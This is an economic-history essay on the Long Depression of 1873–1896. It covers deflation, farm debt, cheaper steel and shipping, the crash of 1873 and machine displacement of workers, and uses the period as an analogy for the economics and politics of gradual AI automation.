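# The Long Depression of 1873–1896 as a Guide to the Politics of Gradual AI Automation

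## What the Long Depression was and why it is compared with AI

The Long Depression is the period from 1873 to 1896, when prices fell across most of the industrial world. People at the time called it the Great Depression, and historians kept that name until it came to mean the depression of the 1930s. It began with a financial crash in Vienna and New York. Over the next two decades, railways, steamships and cheap steel cut the cost of making and moving goods, while one country after another tied its currency to gold. Economists still dispute how much of the fall in prices came from these technologies and how much from the gold standard.

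Output grew during the Long Depression, and in Britain, the United States and Germany the average wage bought more in 1896 than in 1873. Yet many people who lived through the period were sure they were in a depression. The American economist Edward Bemis wrote *The Demand for More Money* (1896) for a theological journal, just after a leading American missionary board had cut its missionaries' salaries by a tenth for lack of donations. He described employers ruined by falling markets and tens of thousands of willing workers without a job.

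Bemis did not deny that industry had made great progress since 1873, but he argued that business had grown more slowly than in the previous twenty-three years and that businessmen were more discouraged. He noted that British income-tax assessments tripled between 1857 and 1875, then rose by only 35% up to 1893. American foreign trade tripled in value from 1850 to 1873 and grew by about half from 1873 to 1895. Both comparisons are nominal, meaning they are not adjusted for changes in prices. Nominal growth understates real growth when prices fall, so falling prices account for part of the slowdown Bemis described. But he adds that the physical bulk of trade also grew more slowly after 1873.

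### Prices, output and wages

The general price level is the average price of everything people buy, measured with an index. The table gives living costs and wages in three countries, using figures Gerhard Bry (1960) compiled in *Appendix A* of a history of German wages. Each country's 1913 level is set to 100, so the figures show change within a country but not which country's level was higher. The last row comes from Bry's chapter *Wages in Germany, Great Britain, and the United States* (1960) and covers a longer span. It gives income per head, which is closely related to output per head.

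| | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living costs, 1873 to 1896 | 119 to 81 (−32%) | 125 to 85 (−32%) | 80 to 72 (−10%) |
| Nominal weekly wages, 1873 to 1896 | 90 to 88 (−2%) | 75 to 71 (−5%) | 63 to 68 (+8%) |
| Real weekly wages, 1873 to 1896 | 76 to 109 (+43%) | 60 to 84 (+40%) | 79 to 94 (+19%) |
| Real income per head, 1871 to 1913 | doubled | trebled | doubled |

The income row includes seventeen years of rising prices after 1896, so it overstates what people had gained by that year. In Bry's German series, which fit the period more closely, industrial output rose from 23 in 1873 to 53 in 1896, and real national income rose from 39 in 1877 to 74 in 1896, though population growth accounts for some of the increase. Bordo and Filardo, in *1873-96: a good deflation that turned somewhat bad*, estimate that across the industrial world prices fell about 2% a year in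 many countries while economic growth was 2–3%.

How far prices fell depends on the index. *Inflation* (Allen 2003), a House of Commons Library paper, shows a fall of only about 18% for Britain, from 10.4 to 8.5. That series covers all consumer spending, weighted by what people bought in 1938, whereas Bry's British figures follow an older index of living costs. With Allen's prices, British real wages rise by about a fifth instead of 43%. The American estimates agree more closely, with the Minneapolis Fed's consumer price index dropping from 36 to 25, or 31%. For Germany, the Bundesbank's *Purchasing power equivalents of historical amounts in German currencies* implies a fall of about 8%, close to Bry's 10%.

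Prices also fell unevenly in these series. Most of the decline in the Minneapolis Fed's index came by 1879, and the index stayed at 27 from 1884 to 1893. In the Bundesbank's figures, a mark bought no more in 1891 than in 1873, because German prices had recovered from their earlier fall. "Twenty years of falling prices" therefore describes the United States and Britain only loosely, and Germany even less accurately.

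Prices fell further for producers than for shoppers. A German wholesale price index of raw materials and half-finished goods fell by 40%, four times as much as living costs. Bemis, using the British statistician Augustus Sauerbeck's tables, put wholesale prices in Western Europe in 1895 at 45% below their 1873 level. Farmers and ironmasters sold at wholesale prices, while household budgets also included rent and shopkeepers' costs, which were less likely to fall.

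Wage earners did not gain steadily either. American real wages stood at 60 in 1873 and 59 in 1879, so all of the improvement came later. German real wages fell to 70 in 1880 and 1881 before they recovered. Desai (1968), in *The Average Annual Wages of Employees in Industry, Trade, and Transportation*, estimates that German real wages rose by 15% between 1875 and 1895, while Bry's series shows a 6% rise. Both gains are modest for two decades.

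Bry's wage series mostly track rates of pay. A man whose hourly rate bought more bread in 1894 was no better off if he had no work, and the series leave out farmers who worked their own land. Even the workers who did gain saw little of it in their pay. After twenty-three years the average British worker took home slightly less money than before, and was better off only because prices had fallen.

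### Money, gold and a farm mortgage

A good's relative price is its price compared with those of other goods, and it can fall even while the good's price in money rises. Allen gives the example of cheddar, which cost thirty times as much in Britain in 2002 as in 1923. The general price level had risen thirty-seven times, so cheddar had become about 19% cheaper in real terms. Deflation is a fall in the general price level itself. A fall in the price of wheat alone is a change in relative prices, but if wheat, cotton, iron and clothing all get cheaper and little else rises in price to offset them, the result is deflation.

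Whether a fall in some prices turns into deflation depends largely on money, and in the late nineteenth century money depended on gold. Under the gold standard, a country fixed its currency to a weight of gold. One German mark, for instance, was worth 1/2790 of a kilogram of fine gold, according to the Bundesbank. According to *Good versus Bad Deflation* (Bordo, Landon Lane and Redish, 2004), the world's demand for gold money and its supply set the general price level, which each country largely had to accept. World gold output was flat and fairly low from 1870 to 1890 while trade and production grew. A modern central bank instead targets inflation, usually 2% a year, and can create money to meet that target.

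Falling prices do the most damage where people have signed contracts for fixed sums of money. A farmer who owes $80 a year in mortgage interest must sell 80 bushels of wheat to pay it when the price is $1.00 a bushel, and 133 bushels when the price is $0.60. His contract hasn't changed, but his debt burden, which is what he must repay measured in goods or hours of work, has risen by two-thirds.

Suppose the farm sells 400 bushels a year. At the old price that brings in $400, or $320 after interest, and at the new price it brings in $240, or $160 after interest. American living costs fell by about a third over the period, so $160 now buys what $235 bought before, and the farmer is about a quarter poorer. A neighbour with the same harvest and no mortgage sees income fall from $400 to $240, which buys what $353 used to buy, a loss of 12%. The neighbour is poorer because the price of wheat fell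 further than other prices. The rest of the first farmer's loss comes from the mortgage, because the interest stayed at $80 a year while prices fell.

A better plough or a cheaper railway could keep the farmer's debt from taking more hours of work to repay, but only if the same labour yielded two-thirds more wheat. Bemis illustrated the point with straw hats. In 1870 a hatter makes a hundred hats in a hundred hours and sells them at a dollar each. By 1895 he makes two hundred hats in the same time and sells them at fifty cents each. Each dollar he owes still takes an hour to earn, so on his debt the benefit of twenty-five years of progress goes to the lender.

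Bemis estimated how much money falling prices transferred from debtors to creditors across the United States. He started with the roughly $20 billion that Americans owed each other and Europeans, subtracted a quarter for people who were both borrowers and lenders, and applied a 2% annual fall in prices to the remaining $15 billion. This gave $300 million a year, or $24 per family. The estimate is probably too high. Bemis acknowledged that lenders who expect prices to fall will accept lower interest, and that the debtors of 1896 were mostly not the same people as the debtors of 1873. A loan taken out in 1890 had been through only six years of falling prices. But Bemis thought that most borrowers had not foreseen the fall, and Bordo and colleagues describe prices falling 1–3% a year in most countries, a rate that is easy to overlook in any one year but makes a long mortgage much harder to repay.

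### From the machine to the statute book

The farmer's case is part of a longer sequence in which any step may fail to lead to the next. A technology cuts the cost of making or moving something, and prices fall in the trades exposed to it. Incomes in those trades then fall, or employers lay off workers. The people affected organise, and governments respond with new laws, money or force.

Lower costs bring lower prices only where sellers compete, since a monopolist can leave its price unchanged and keep the saving. If competition is strong and a cheaper technique reaches many industries at once, the result is a deflationary technology shock, a technical change large enough to lower prices across a wide range of goods. Scarce gold also lowers prices, without any new technology, and hurts the same debtors. The dispute over what caused the deflation matters because a farmers' revolt against scarce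 money is weaker evidence about technology than a revolt against cheap imported grain.

Lower prices need not mean lower incomes either. That depends partly on demand elasticity, the percentage by which purchases of a good rise when its price falls by 1%. After a 40% price cut, a trade must sell two-thirds more to take in the same money. People who can already afford enough bread won't eat that much more of it, but they may well travel far more when fares drop. It also depends on whose costs have fallen. A grower on the American plains who pays less for freight can accept a lower price in Liverpool, but an English grower whose costs have not changed cannot. For employees, the equivalent loss is displacement, the loss of tasks or jobs to machines. New tasks, meaning work that the technology creates and employers hire people to do, can offset that loss.

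Organisation is the step that writers most easily take for granted. Hard times can break up the groups that might protest, and Bemis complained in 1896 that unions built up over many years had suddenly lost half their members. Farmers had a grievance that was easier to share. They believed that crop prices had fallen faster than the prices of the manufactured goods they bought, according to the NBER's summary of *Good versus Bad Deflation* (2004). Finally, governments facing the same cheap grain may choose different responses.

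The same chain can occur without deflation. A translator with a mortgage, whose fee per page drops by 40% because software does most of the job, is in the same position as the farmer, even if prices overall are rising by 2% a year.

### The railway comparison in 2025 and 2026

Most writers who compare AI with the railways start from the investment boom. For *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself*, Derek Thompson (2025) interviewed Richard White, a historian of the American transcontinental railroads. White describes promoters who built with other people's money, took their profits early and left the losses to bondholders and shareholders. The new lines opened up land whose crops glutted the market, and railroad failures set off most of the crashes of the period. Thompson draws a warning from this about bubbles and about politics, since anger at railroad monopolies fed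 into the reform movements of the following decades.

Thompson sees one close similarity in how heavily the whole economy depended on a single industry. By November 2025, AI-related shares had supplied 75% of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT launched three years earlier. He also notes two differences. Government money and land grants launched the transcontinental railroads, while rich private companies are paying for AI. The railroads relied on debt, which the AI companies had mostly avoided. Thompson adds that this might be changing fast, since Bank of America's researchers had just reported a surge in borrowing for AI data centres in September and October 2025.

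Adrian Wooldridge (2025), in *AI's Future May Be Written in Railroads' Past*, also finds extraordinary parallels between the two booms, and warnings and lessons in them. He argues that the railways shrank physical space, while the digital revolution opened up and organised a new kind of space. *The Panic of 1873 seems eerily familiar* (The Spectator Australia, June 2026), a review of Liaquat Ahamed's book *1873*, calls American railroads the AI investment of their day and regrets that Ahamed did not pursue the connection. Ahamed's own argument weakens any simple parallel, because he thinks the panic might have passed as one more minor setback if the major powers had not overhauled their currencies at the same time. If he is right, much of the misery came from a monetary mistake that central banks today need not repeat.

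Paul Krugman is warier of relying on any single precedent. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (2026), he observes that other commentators have drawn heavily on electrification, whose benefits took decades to arrive, and asks for equal attention to the long boom after the Second World War and to the computer boom of the 1990s, which faded early. The warning also applies to the Long Depression, which is one episode and took place under a currency system that no longer exists.

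The Long Depression is a natural comparison, at least in its pace, for gradual AI automation, in which AI takes over tasks sector by sector over one or more decades rather than most work within a few years. British and American living costs fell by about 1.7% a year between 1873 and 1896 in Bry's figures, and railways and steamships took decades to reach the trades they disrupted. An AI transition that spread through most occupations in three years would have no counterpart in this period.

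The outcome at stake is political stability, meaning that the constitutional order holds and people settle conflicts by votes, bargaining and law. A country can make large policy changes and remain stable in this sense, for example if its parliament doubles tariffs or sets up state insurance by an ordinary vote, however bitter the debate. It is no longer stable if a government loses an election and refuses to leave.

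## Railways, steamships and steel: costs, prices and the crash of 1873

Between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s, the cost of carrying a bushel of wheat from Chicago to Liverpool fell by more than half. Steel rails made heavy trains possible, better engines left ships more room for cargo, and the telegraph let merchants trade without large stocks. The Suez Canal lowered the cost of trade with Asia by shortening the route. These savings built up year by year. The financial crash of 1873 came near the start of this period and stopped much of America's railway building, so a person who lost money in the 1870s could easily confuse the effects of the crash with those of the machines.

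### How steel made rail freight cheaper

The early railways used wrought iron rails. Ironworkers made the iron in small batches by stirring molten pig iron until it stiffened, and a mill then heated a pile of iron bars and rolled them into a rail. The welds between the bars were weak and the metal contained streaks of slag, so the top of the rail split and peeled under heavy wheels. Steel is harder than wrought iron because it contains more carbon, and a mill could roll a steel rail from a single cast block, with no welds.

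Until the 1850s steel cost too much for anything as heavy as track. Henry Bessemer's process, which he patented in Britain in 1856, blew air through several tons of molten pig iron. The oxygen burned off the carbon and other impurities, which released enough heat to keep the metal liquid without extra fuel. One batch took about twenty minutes. The open-hearth process, in use from the 1860s, melted pig iron and scrap together over several hours, which gave the steelmaker time to test the metal and correct the mixture. Both processes at first needed ore with little phosphorus. In the late 1870s Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist found a furnace lining that removed phosphorus, which made large ore fields in continental Europe usable for steel.

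In May 1862 a British railway laid two steel rails at Chalk Farm in London, opposite the best iron ones. By August 1865, according to Kimes Steel's *The ASCE Tee Rail*, a history on a rail supplier's website, the steel rails had worn down by about a quarter of an inch, while eight iron rails had worn out on both faces and a ninth was in use. American railways reported in 1869 that steel outlasted between thirteen and seventeen sets of iron.

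Price was the remaining obstacle. An American mill first rolled steel rails commercially in August 1867, according to Today in Science History's *First U.S. Bessemer Steel Rails*, and the average price that year was about $166 a ton. Kimes Steel gives $28.50 for 1885 and $17.62 for 1898. The price therefore fell 9.3% a year up to 1885 and 3.6% a year afterwards. A paper dollar in 1867 was worth only about 72 cents in gold, so the gold price started nearer $120 and fell closer to 6% a year than 7% over the whole period.

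David Wells, an American economist and formerly the federal government's special commissioner of revenue, published an account of the period's economic changes in 1889. He put the price of Bessemer steel in England at $80 a ton in 1873 and under $20 in 1886, a fall of about 10% a year. Part of that fall came from the end of a boom. Bessemer rails had sold for between £10 and £18 a ton in the years before 1875, according to Chest of Books' *Progress Of Bessemer Steel*, and $80 was about £16, near the top of that range. But steel was also getting cheaper to make. Wells reported that a ton of steel rails took 10,000 pounds of coal in 1868 and 5,000 pounds twenty years later.

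Steel rails lowered the price of freight mainly by allowing heavier trains. Newcomb (1898), in *Changes in the Rates of Charge for Railway and Other Transportation Services*, gathered railway accounts from across the United States for the Department of Agriculture and converted the paper-dollar figures into gold. The average charge for carrying one ton one mile fell from 1.613 cents in 1873 to 0.806 cents in 1896, a fall of 3.0% a year. Over the same years the average load of a freight train rose from 93 tons to 199. A train therefore earned slightly more per mile in 1896 ($1.63) than in 1873 ($1.50), although the charge per ton had halved.

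The rate fell fastest before 1879. In Newcomb's gold series it dropped 5.4% a year from 1873 to 1879 and 2.1% a year from then until 1896. In FRED's *Revenue Per Freight Ton-Mile, Thirteen Railroads for United States*, it fell from 1.641 cents to 0.902 cents by 1879, and only to 0.803 cents by 1890. American mills did not make more steel rails than iron ones until 1877, so steel alone cannot explain the faster early fall. Competition among railways short of money is a likelier reason.

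### Engines, iron hulls and the Suez Canal

Early ocean steamers burned so much coal that they had little room for freight. Wells gave the example of a ship able to carry 3,000 tons. With the old engines it might need 2,200 tons of coal for a long voyage, leaving room for 800 tons of freight. With a compound engine it could make the voyage on 800 tons of coal and carry 2,200 tons of freight.

In a simple engine, steam pushes a piston once and then escapes to the condenser with much of its pressure unused. A compound engine passes the steam from a small high-pressure cylinder into a larger low-pressure one, where it expands further and does more work. Engineers compared the two on one ship, the *Juno*, which burned 92 tons of coal per voyage with its original engines. A new boiler and a better condenser cut this to 82.5 tons, and converting the engines to compound working cut it to 49 tons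 but slowed the ship by 0.7 knots. In the 1880s, triple-expansion engines, which use the steam three times, reduced coal use again.

Iron hulls made larger ships possible. A very long wooden hull flexes and leaks, and its thick timbers take up space that could hold cargo. Shipbuilders then switched from iron to steel even faster than they had from wood to iron. Steel made up about 1% of the material in new British steamships in 1878, and by 1887 the yards were using eight times as much steel as iron. A shipbuilder's circular of that year offered steel freighters at about £7 per ton of cargo capacity, down from £12 or £13 a few years before.

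The Suez Canal opened in 1869 and removed the long detour around Africa. Wells wrote that the round trip to India by sail had taken six to eight months, while a steamer now went from London to Calcutta in under thirty days. Sailing ships were badly suited to the canal, so the new route also gave steamers an advantage over them. Grain freight from Bombay to England fell from 32.5 cents a bushel in 1880 to 16.2 cents in 1885, which helped Indian wheat compete with American wheat in Europe.

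The lowest lasting rate for shipping grain from New York to Liverpool was about 12 cents a bushel in 1860, and the average rate in 1886 was 5 cents, a fall of at least 3.3% a year. Marine engineering was one cause, and the cattle trade was another. Harley found that ships carrying live cattle to Britain competed for bulk cargo to fill their spare space. Freight charges on the cattle covered most of the cost of the voyage, so grain travelled very cheaply.

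Wheat prices were falling too, so freight rates fell much less relative to them. Persson (2002), in *Mind the Gap!*, collected weekly wheat prices and freight rates for the second half of the century. Ocean freight cost 11.0% of the New York price of wheat in the 1850s, 12.6% in 1871–80, 7.0% in 1886–95 and 8.5% in 1896–1900. Persson calls this a modest decline that began only in the last quarter of the century. Jacks and Pendakur found no evidence that cheaper shipping was the main cause of the late nineteenth-century boom in world trade, and gave more weight to rising incomes.

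### The telegraph, warehouses and middlemen

Before the first lasting Atlantic telegraph cable in 1866, news crossed the ocean about as fast as cargo. London merchants acted on old New York prices, and could wait a month to learn how New York had responded to news from London. They protected themselves by keeping large stocks and trading only when the price difference was big enough to cover the risk.

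Persson split the gap between London and New York prices for the same grade of wheat into freight, insurance, port charges and a remainder. The gap averaged 22.0% of the New York price in 1855–58 and 13.9% in 1892–1900, a fall of 8.1 percentage points. Freight accounts for 2.3 points of the fall and the remainder for 4.9. Persson thinks the remainder fell because the telegraph and the commercial press made markets more efficient.

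The evidence for insurance and port charges is thin, and because the estimate is a remainder, it also includes any cost that Persson failed to measure. But he points to France, where grain prices in different towns adjusted to one another much faster in the 1860s than in the 1820s. Goods travelled at almost the same speed in both decades, and the main change was that the telegraph had linked the big markets. Ejrnæs and Persson (2006), in *The Gains from Improved Market Efficiency*, found a similar improvement in the wheat trade between Chicago and Liverpool.

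The telegraph and the canal together took business away from English merchants. When goods took half a year to arrive, it made sense to keep large central stores of Indian and Chinese produce in England. Once a buyer could order by cable and receive the cargo in a month, he could leave the stock in India until he needed it. Wells described a Boston merchant who cabled Calcutta one morning to buy hides and sacking if the price was right. By the next afternoon his agent had replied that he had bought the goods, hired a ship and begun loading. Britain's share of India's exports fell from 53% in 1871 to 37% in 1885, while India's total exports rose by almost half.

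### The grain invasion

The grain invasion was the surge in European imports of cheap American and Russian grain after about 1870. Trade volumes alone do not show that transport caused it. Findlay and O'Rourke point out in *Commodity Market Integration, 1500–2000* that trade can grow for reasons unrelated to market integration, so the better test is whether prices of the same good in different places move together. The table shows the price gaps beside the other series and converts each into an average yearly fall.

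| | Start | End | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel rails, United States, per ton | $166 in 1867 | $17.62 in 1898 | 7.0% |
| Bessemer steel, England, per ton | $80 in 1873 | under $20 in 1886 | about 10% |
| Rail freight, United States, per ton-mile, in gold | 1.61 cents in 1873 | 0.81 cents in 1896 | 3.0% |
| Wheat freight, Chicago to New York by lake and canal, per bushel | 16.9 cents in 1873 | 5.4 cents in 1896 | 4.9% |
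| Grain freight, New York to Liverpool, per bushel | 12 cents in 1860 | 5 cents in 1886 | 3.3% |
| Wheat price gap, New York to London | 26.5% in 1855–64 | 13.9% in 1892–1900 | 1.8% |
| Wheat price gap, Chicago to Britain (rough estimate) | 43–49% around 1870 | 22% in the 1890s | about 3% |
| American export price of wheat, per bushel | $1.15 in 1873 | $0.65 in 1896 | 2.5% |

Steel prices and freight rates fell faster than American living costs, which fell by about 1.7% a year over the period.

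Historians disagree about how far the gap in wheat prices between Chicago and Liverpool closed. Charts by Knick Harley, and later by Kevin O'Rourke and Jeffrey Williamson, show it almost disappearing around the turn of the century. Persson objects that these charts compare different grades of wheat. The price of English white wheat relative to American red could move by 25–30% within a year as the quality of the harvests changed. The same kind of comparison makes wheat look cheaper in Denmark, which imported it, than in the United States, which can't be right if the grain was the same.

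The estimate in the table avoids the problem by combining figures for two legs of the journey. According to Newcomb, freight from Chicago to New York added about 17.5% to the Chicago price in 1867–72 and 7% in 1892–97. Persson's price gap between New York and London covers the ocean leg. He has no comparable quotations between 1864 and 1878, so the early figure uses an ocean gap from about a decade earlier. By this estimate, the gap between Chicago and London roughly halved but was still about a fifth in the 1890s.

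A farmer in the American West received roughly the Liverpool price minus the cost of transporting the wheat there. When that cost fell, growers and buyers shared the saving, so prices should have risen on American farms and fallen in Britain. Klein, Persson and Sharp (2023), in *Populism and the First Wave of Globalization*, credit this account to Harley and contrast it with the anger of American farmers, who felt no such gain. Cheaper freight also made it worth ploughing land that had been too far from a market. By the end of the century Kansas, Nebraska and the Dakotas had become major wheat states, and their harvests pushed the price down for everyone.

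Carrying a bushel from Chicago to New York cost 11.5 cents less in 1896 than in 1873, while the export price fell by 50 cents. Even with ocean shipping included, the direct saving on freight explains much less than half of the decline. The new land accounts for some of the rest, and the gold standard may too.

European growers lost out whatever the mix of causes. O'Rourke (1997), in *The European Grain Invasion, 1870–1913*, found that cheap grain lowered farmland rents throughout Europe. British farmers grew far less grain. Danish farmers, whose country had been a net grain exporter in the 1860s, began importing grain and turned to bacon and butter. Governments elsewhere raised tariffs. Persson adds that near the end of the century, freight and other trading costs still protected European farmers as much as a tariff of around 15% would have.

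### Wells on capital that inventions destroyed

Wells thought the destruction of old wealth was the surest sign of material progress, and the Suez Canal was his main example. By some estimates, he wrote, it destroyed the value of two million tons of sailing ships. The steamers that replaced them also lost their value quickly. Owners had paid high prices for new steamers in 1870–73, but ships built two years later used less coal, and by 1875–76 most of the earlier vessels had sold for half their cost or less. Within another decade the same thing had happened to the steamers of 1875–76.

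American mills had almost stopped making iron rails by 1883, leaving little use for the furnaces and rolling mills built for them. Italian rice growers lost part of their export market to Burmese rice shipped through the Suez Canal. Italy imported about 12,000 tons of Eastern rice in 1878 and 58,000 tons in 1887. Bombay merchants complained that the margin between producer and consumer had become very narrow, partly because people with no knowledge of the trade could now raise money and enter it.

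Some of these assets lost value without being destroyed. The world still had 11.2 million tons of sailing ships in 1885, sixteen years after the canal opened, although the total fell by an eighth in the next two years. When a steamer that cost £40,000 sold for £20,000, the first owner lost half his money, but the second could carry cargo more cheaply because he had paid less for the ship. Much of what owners lost when better machines appeared therefore ended up as lower freight rates for other people. An owner who had borrowed to buy the ship was worse off still, because his debt did not fall with the ship's value.

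### Railways on borrowed money

A railway has to spend nearly all its capital before it earns anything. American companies raised much of the money by selling fixed-interest bonds, many of them to Europeans. The Spectator Australia repeats an estimate by the journalist Robin Wigglesworth that American railroad bonds equalled a third of the country's GDP by 1890.

The crash began in Vienna on 9 May 1873, when a speculative market in real estate collapsed. Shares there fell more than 70% that year, and shares in Berlin fell 30%. European investors became reluctant to buy American railway bonds, and Jay Cooke's bank depended on such buyers. Cooke had become famous for selling government bonds during the Civil War and was now trying to finance the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. His bank had lent the railway its own funds while waiting for bonds to sell. The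 bank closed on 18 September, and the New York Stock Exchange then shut for ten days.

Companies that could no longer sell bonds stopped laying track. American railways' use of rails fell by half between 1872 and 1877 and did not pass its 1872 level until 1880, according to FRED's *Rail Consumption for United States*.

Lines already in service had a different problem, which was falling revenue. By Newcomb's figures, freight revenue fell from about $5,520 per mile of line in 1872 to $4,050 in 1876, though each mile carried slightly more traffic. Suppose a company earns $5,500 per mile, spends $3,300 running its trains and owes $1,800 in interest, which leaves $400. If its revenue drops to $4,050 and its running costs stay the same, it has only $750 to pay the $1,800 in interest.

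Many railway companies stopped paying their bondholders. A court then usually appointed a receiver to run the railway while the creditors argued over what was left. A railway in receivership could cut its rates further than a solvent competitor because it was not paying its bondholders for the time being, so the crash helped to lower freight rates. This is probably one reason rates fell much faster before 1879 than after, even though steel rails kept getting cheaper.

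### How long the contraction lasted

The National Bureau of Economic Research's *US Business Cycle Expansions and Contractions* dates the American contraction from October 1873 to March 1879. Economists treat the dates set by this private body as official. By these dates, the contraction lasted 65 months, longer than the 43 months from 1929 to 1933.

*An Improved Annual Chronology of U.S. Business Cycles since the 1790's* (Davis, 2005) dates the U.S. contraction from 1873 to 1875, whereas the NBER's annual dates extend it to 1878. Davis built a yearly index from 43 series of physical output in manufacturing and mining, measured in units such as tons and yards. It includes no prices. In this chronology, a contraction starts after output peaks and ends in the last year of the decline.

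Davis traces the difference to how the NBER chose its early dates. In the 1920s Willard Thorp read old newspapers and trade journals and summed up each year in a phrase such as "prosperity" or "depression". Newspapers printed the prices of cotton, flour and iron but rarely the quantities sold, and Thorp also checked his judgments against wholesale prices, so a year when prices kept falling looked bad even if output had recovered. Reporters were also quicker to notice the start of a slump than the end of one. Of the twenty-one contractions before the First World War that appear in both lists, twenty start in the same year in each, but eight end earlier in Davis's.

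Between 1873 and 1896, the United States was in contraction for thirteen of twenty-three years by the NBER's yearly dates, and for seven by Davis's. A Cato Institute article on American recessions adopts Davis's dating and notes that Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had already doubted the official NBER dating in 1963. It adds that even the estimates behind the official dating show no fall in real national output. The Spectator Australia puts the fall in American industrial production at only 6%.

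The case for a short contraction is strong, but it rests on totals. Davis's index covers industry, not the whole economy, and yearly figures can hide a slump that begins and ends within a few months. Some trades stayed depressed well after 1875. An iron company that sold rails would have done worse in 1877 than in 1875, because American railways were still buying half as many rails as in 1872.

### Telling the crash from the fall in costs

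Wells treated the economic troubles since 1873 as one disturbance. Because it had struck countries at war and at peace, with gold money and with paper money, and with free trade and with tariffs, he concluded that it must have a universal cause, which he identified as new methods of production and transport. But the bond market was also international, and panic spread from Vienna to New York in four months, so the spread of the trouble does not settle which cause was at work.

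Timing is a better guide to whether new technology or the collapse of credit caused a loss. The price of steel rails fell steeply during the 1870s, which should have led railways to buy more, but they bought half as many. This points to the collapse of credit. The owners of sailing ships in the India trade, by contrast, began losing money when the Suez Canal opened, about three and a half years before the Vienna crash. English wheat growers were getting less for their crop in 1896 than in 1879, long after the panic was over. Both causes contributed to the halving of American rail rates, and the series doesn't show exactly how much each mattered.

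The distinction matters because losses from the credit collapse were temporary, while those from new technology lasted. When credit returned after 1879, railway companies began building again, and by 1881 they were using more rails than ever before. But the trade in iron rails did not recover, nor did the shipping of Indian cotton to Europe through English warehouses. Someone who blamed machines for the whole slump would have wrongly expected the railway builders' trouble to last, and someone who blamed bankers would have wrongly told wheat growers to wait for a recovery. A collapse in AI investment would be similarly hard to interpret, since it could put many people out of work without showing that AI had replaced them.

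## Workers and wages, 1873–1896: displacement, wage cuts and strikes

In 1886 the United States government published its first study of how far machines had replaced workers. Congress had created the Bureau of Labor two years earlier, after long pressure from organised labour. Its first commissioner, Carroll Wright, began with industrial depressions because business was bad, especially on the railways, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' short biography *Carroll D. Wright*. In the report, the first *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Labor*, he blamed depressions mainly on overproduction and speculative investment. He also gave figures for each trade on the workers replaced by machines, which Wells and the newspapers repeated.

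### How Wright's agents gathered their figures

Wright was a former patent attorney with no training in statistics. He had run the Massachusetts labour bureau since 1873, when the governor wanted a chief with no ties to the labour movement. *Carroll Wright*, a chapter in the Bureau's official history, describes his method. He thought postal questionnaires were a failure, so he sent agents to the factories with a printed schedule of questions. The agents could explain a question on the spot and consult the firm's account books. Firms answered voluntarily, and the Bureau promised never to print their names. If an owner refused, the agent found another firm.

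On many subjects, the Bureau relied almost entirely on employers. An owner who had bought new machines told the agent how many workers the old method would have needed, and because the Bureau kept his name secret, no outsider could check the answer. Robert Giffen, who ran the British government's labour statistics, said in 1892 that he would trust nobody in the world with some of the inquiries the American agents made. The economist John Commons, who worked with Wright on a later study, thought the agents copied figures accurately but did not understand what they were about.

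Wright reprinted many of the figures in *The Industrial Evolution of the United States* (1895), a textbook for the home-study courses of the Chautauqua Literary and Scientific Circle. A farm-implement maker in a Western state employed 600 men on work that would have taken 2,145 without machines. In a large Eastern factory, 100 people made as many women's boots and shoes as 500 could have made by hand. A carriage that once took one man 35 days to make now took 12. A broom factory that had needed 17 skilled men to make 500 dozen brooms a week now made 1,200 dozen with nine. *Machinery and Labor*, a newspaper summary from August 1886, cited Standard Oil's pipelines, which did the work of at least 10,000 men who would otherwise have hauled the oil to the railways. Other trades had changed much less. In brickmaking, better equipment had displaced about a tenth of the labour, and many brickyards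 had lost nobody.

The figure of 1,545 "displaced" workers measures the labour saved in making ploughs, not the number of people who lost their jobs. It is the difference between the implement maker's actual workforce and the 2,145 men it would have needed to make as many ploughs by the old methods. The firm may never have employed that many men. At the old cost of making a plough, it would have charged more, sold fewer ploughs and hired fewer people to make them.

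### Yearly rates of displacement

Wells wrote that the implement makers' comparison covered fifteen or twenty years. A fall from 2,145 men to 600 is 8.1% a year over fifteen years or 6.2% a year over twenty. The table gives annual rates for other cases that Wells collected, some from Wright's report and others from the census or the Boston businessman and statistician Edward Atkinson.

| | Change | Period | Fall in labour per unit of output, per year |
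|---|---|---|---|
| Farm implements, one firm | 2,145 men to 600 | 15–20 years | 6.2–8.1% |
| Children's shoes, one firm | six workers to one | 30 years | 5.8% |
| Copper mining, United States | output +71%, workers +16% | 1870–80 | 3.8% |
| Print cloth, one New England mill | hours per yard −35% | 1871–84 | 3.2% |
| Anthracite mining, United States | output +83%, workers +33% | 1870–80 | 3.1% |
| Pig iron, one Pennsylvania furnace | 776 to 1,219 tons per worker | 1860–64 to 1875–79 | 3.0% |
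| Boots and shoes, all Massachusetts | 1.52 to 4.2 pairs per worker per day | 1845–85 | 2.5% |
| All production, rough estimate | labour −40% | 1850–86 | 1.4% |

The famous figures come from single firms, and probably from the more advanced ones. In shoemaking, the clearest example, Wright's Eastern factory had cut its labour by 80%, while shoemakers across Massachusetts, the centre of the trade, took forty years to cut theirs by 64%. The estimate for all production, by William Fowler of University College London, is lower still, though it is little more than an informed guess. The labour in a product might halve in ten years in one of the fastest-changing factories, but at Fowler's rate this took about fifty years across the whole economy.

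### The million unemployed of 1885

Wright's best-known estimate was that nearly a million Americans were out of work in 1885. *America's Workmen*, a newspaper report of March 1886, explains how he got it. His agents judged that about 5% of factories, mines and similar establishments were idle all year and perhaps another 5% for part of it. Counting the second group as half idle gives 7.5%, and Wright applied a rate of about that size to the working population.

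Wright's arithmetic works only if that population was about 13 million. The 1880 census counted 3.8 million people in manufacturing, mining and the mechanical trades, so he must have applied the idleness of factories to farms as well, where more than 7.5 million people worked. Farms do not close the way factories do, and the same rate applied to industry alone gives about 290,000 idle workers. Wright also counted closed factories instead of idle people, so he missed workers laid off by factories that were still running and included people from closed factories who had found other work.

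Whatever the true number, most of these people were not out of work for long. Wright dated the depression from early 1882 and thought its effects were wearing off by March 1886. The business newspaper *Bradstreet's* surveyed employers in 33 cities and counted 1,146,000 industrial workers in January 1885 and 1,450,000 in March 1887, a rise of about a quarter. The machines were still there in 1887, so the slump must have caused much of the unemployment of 1885.

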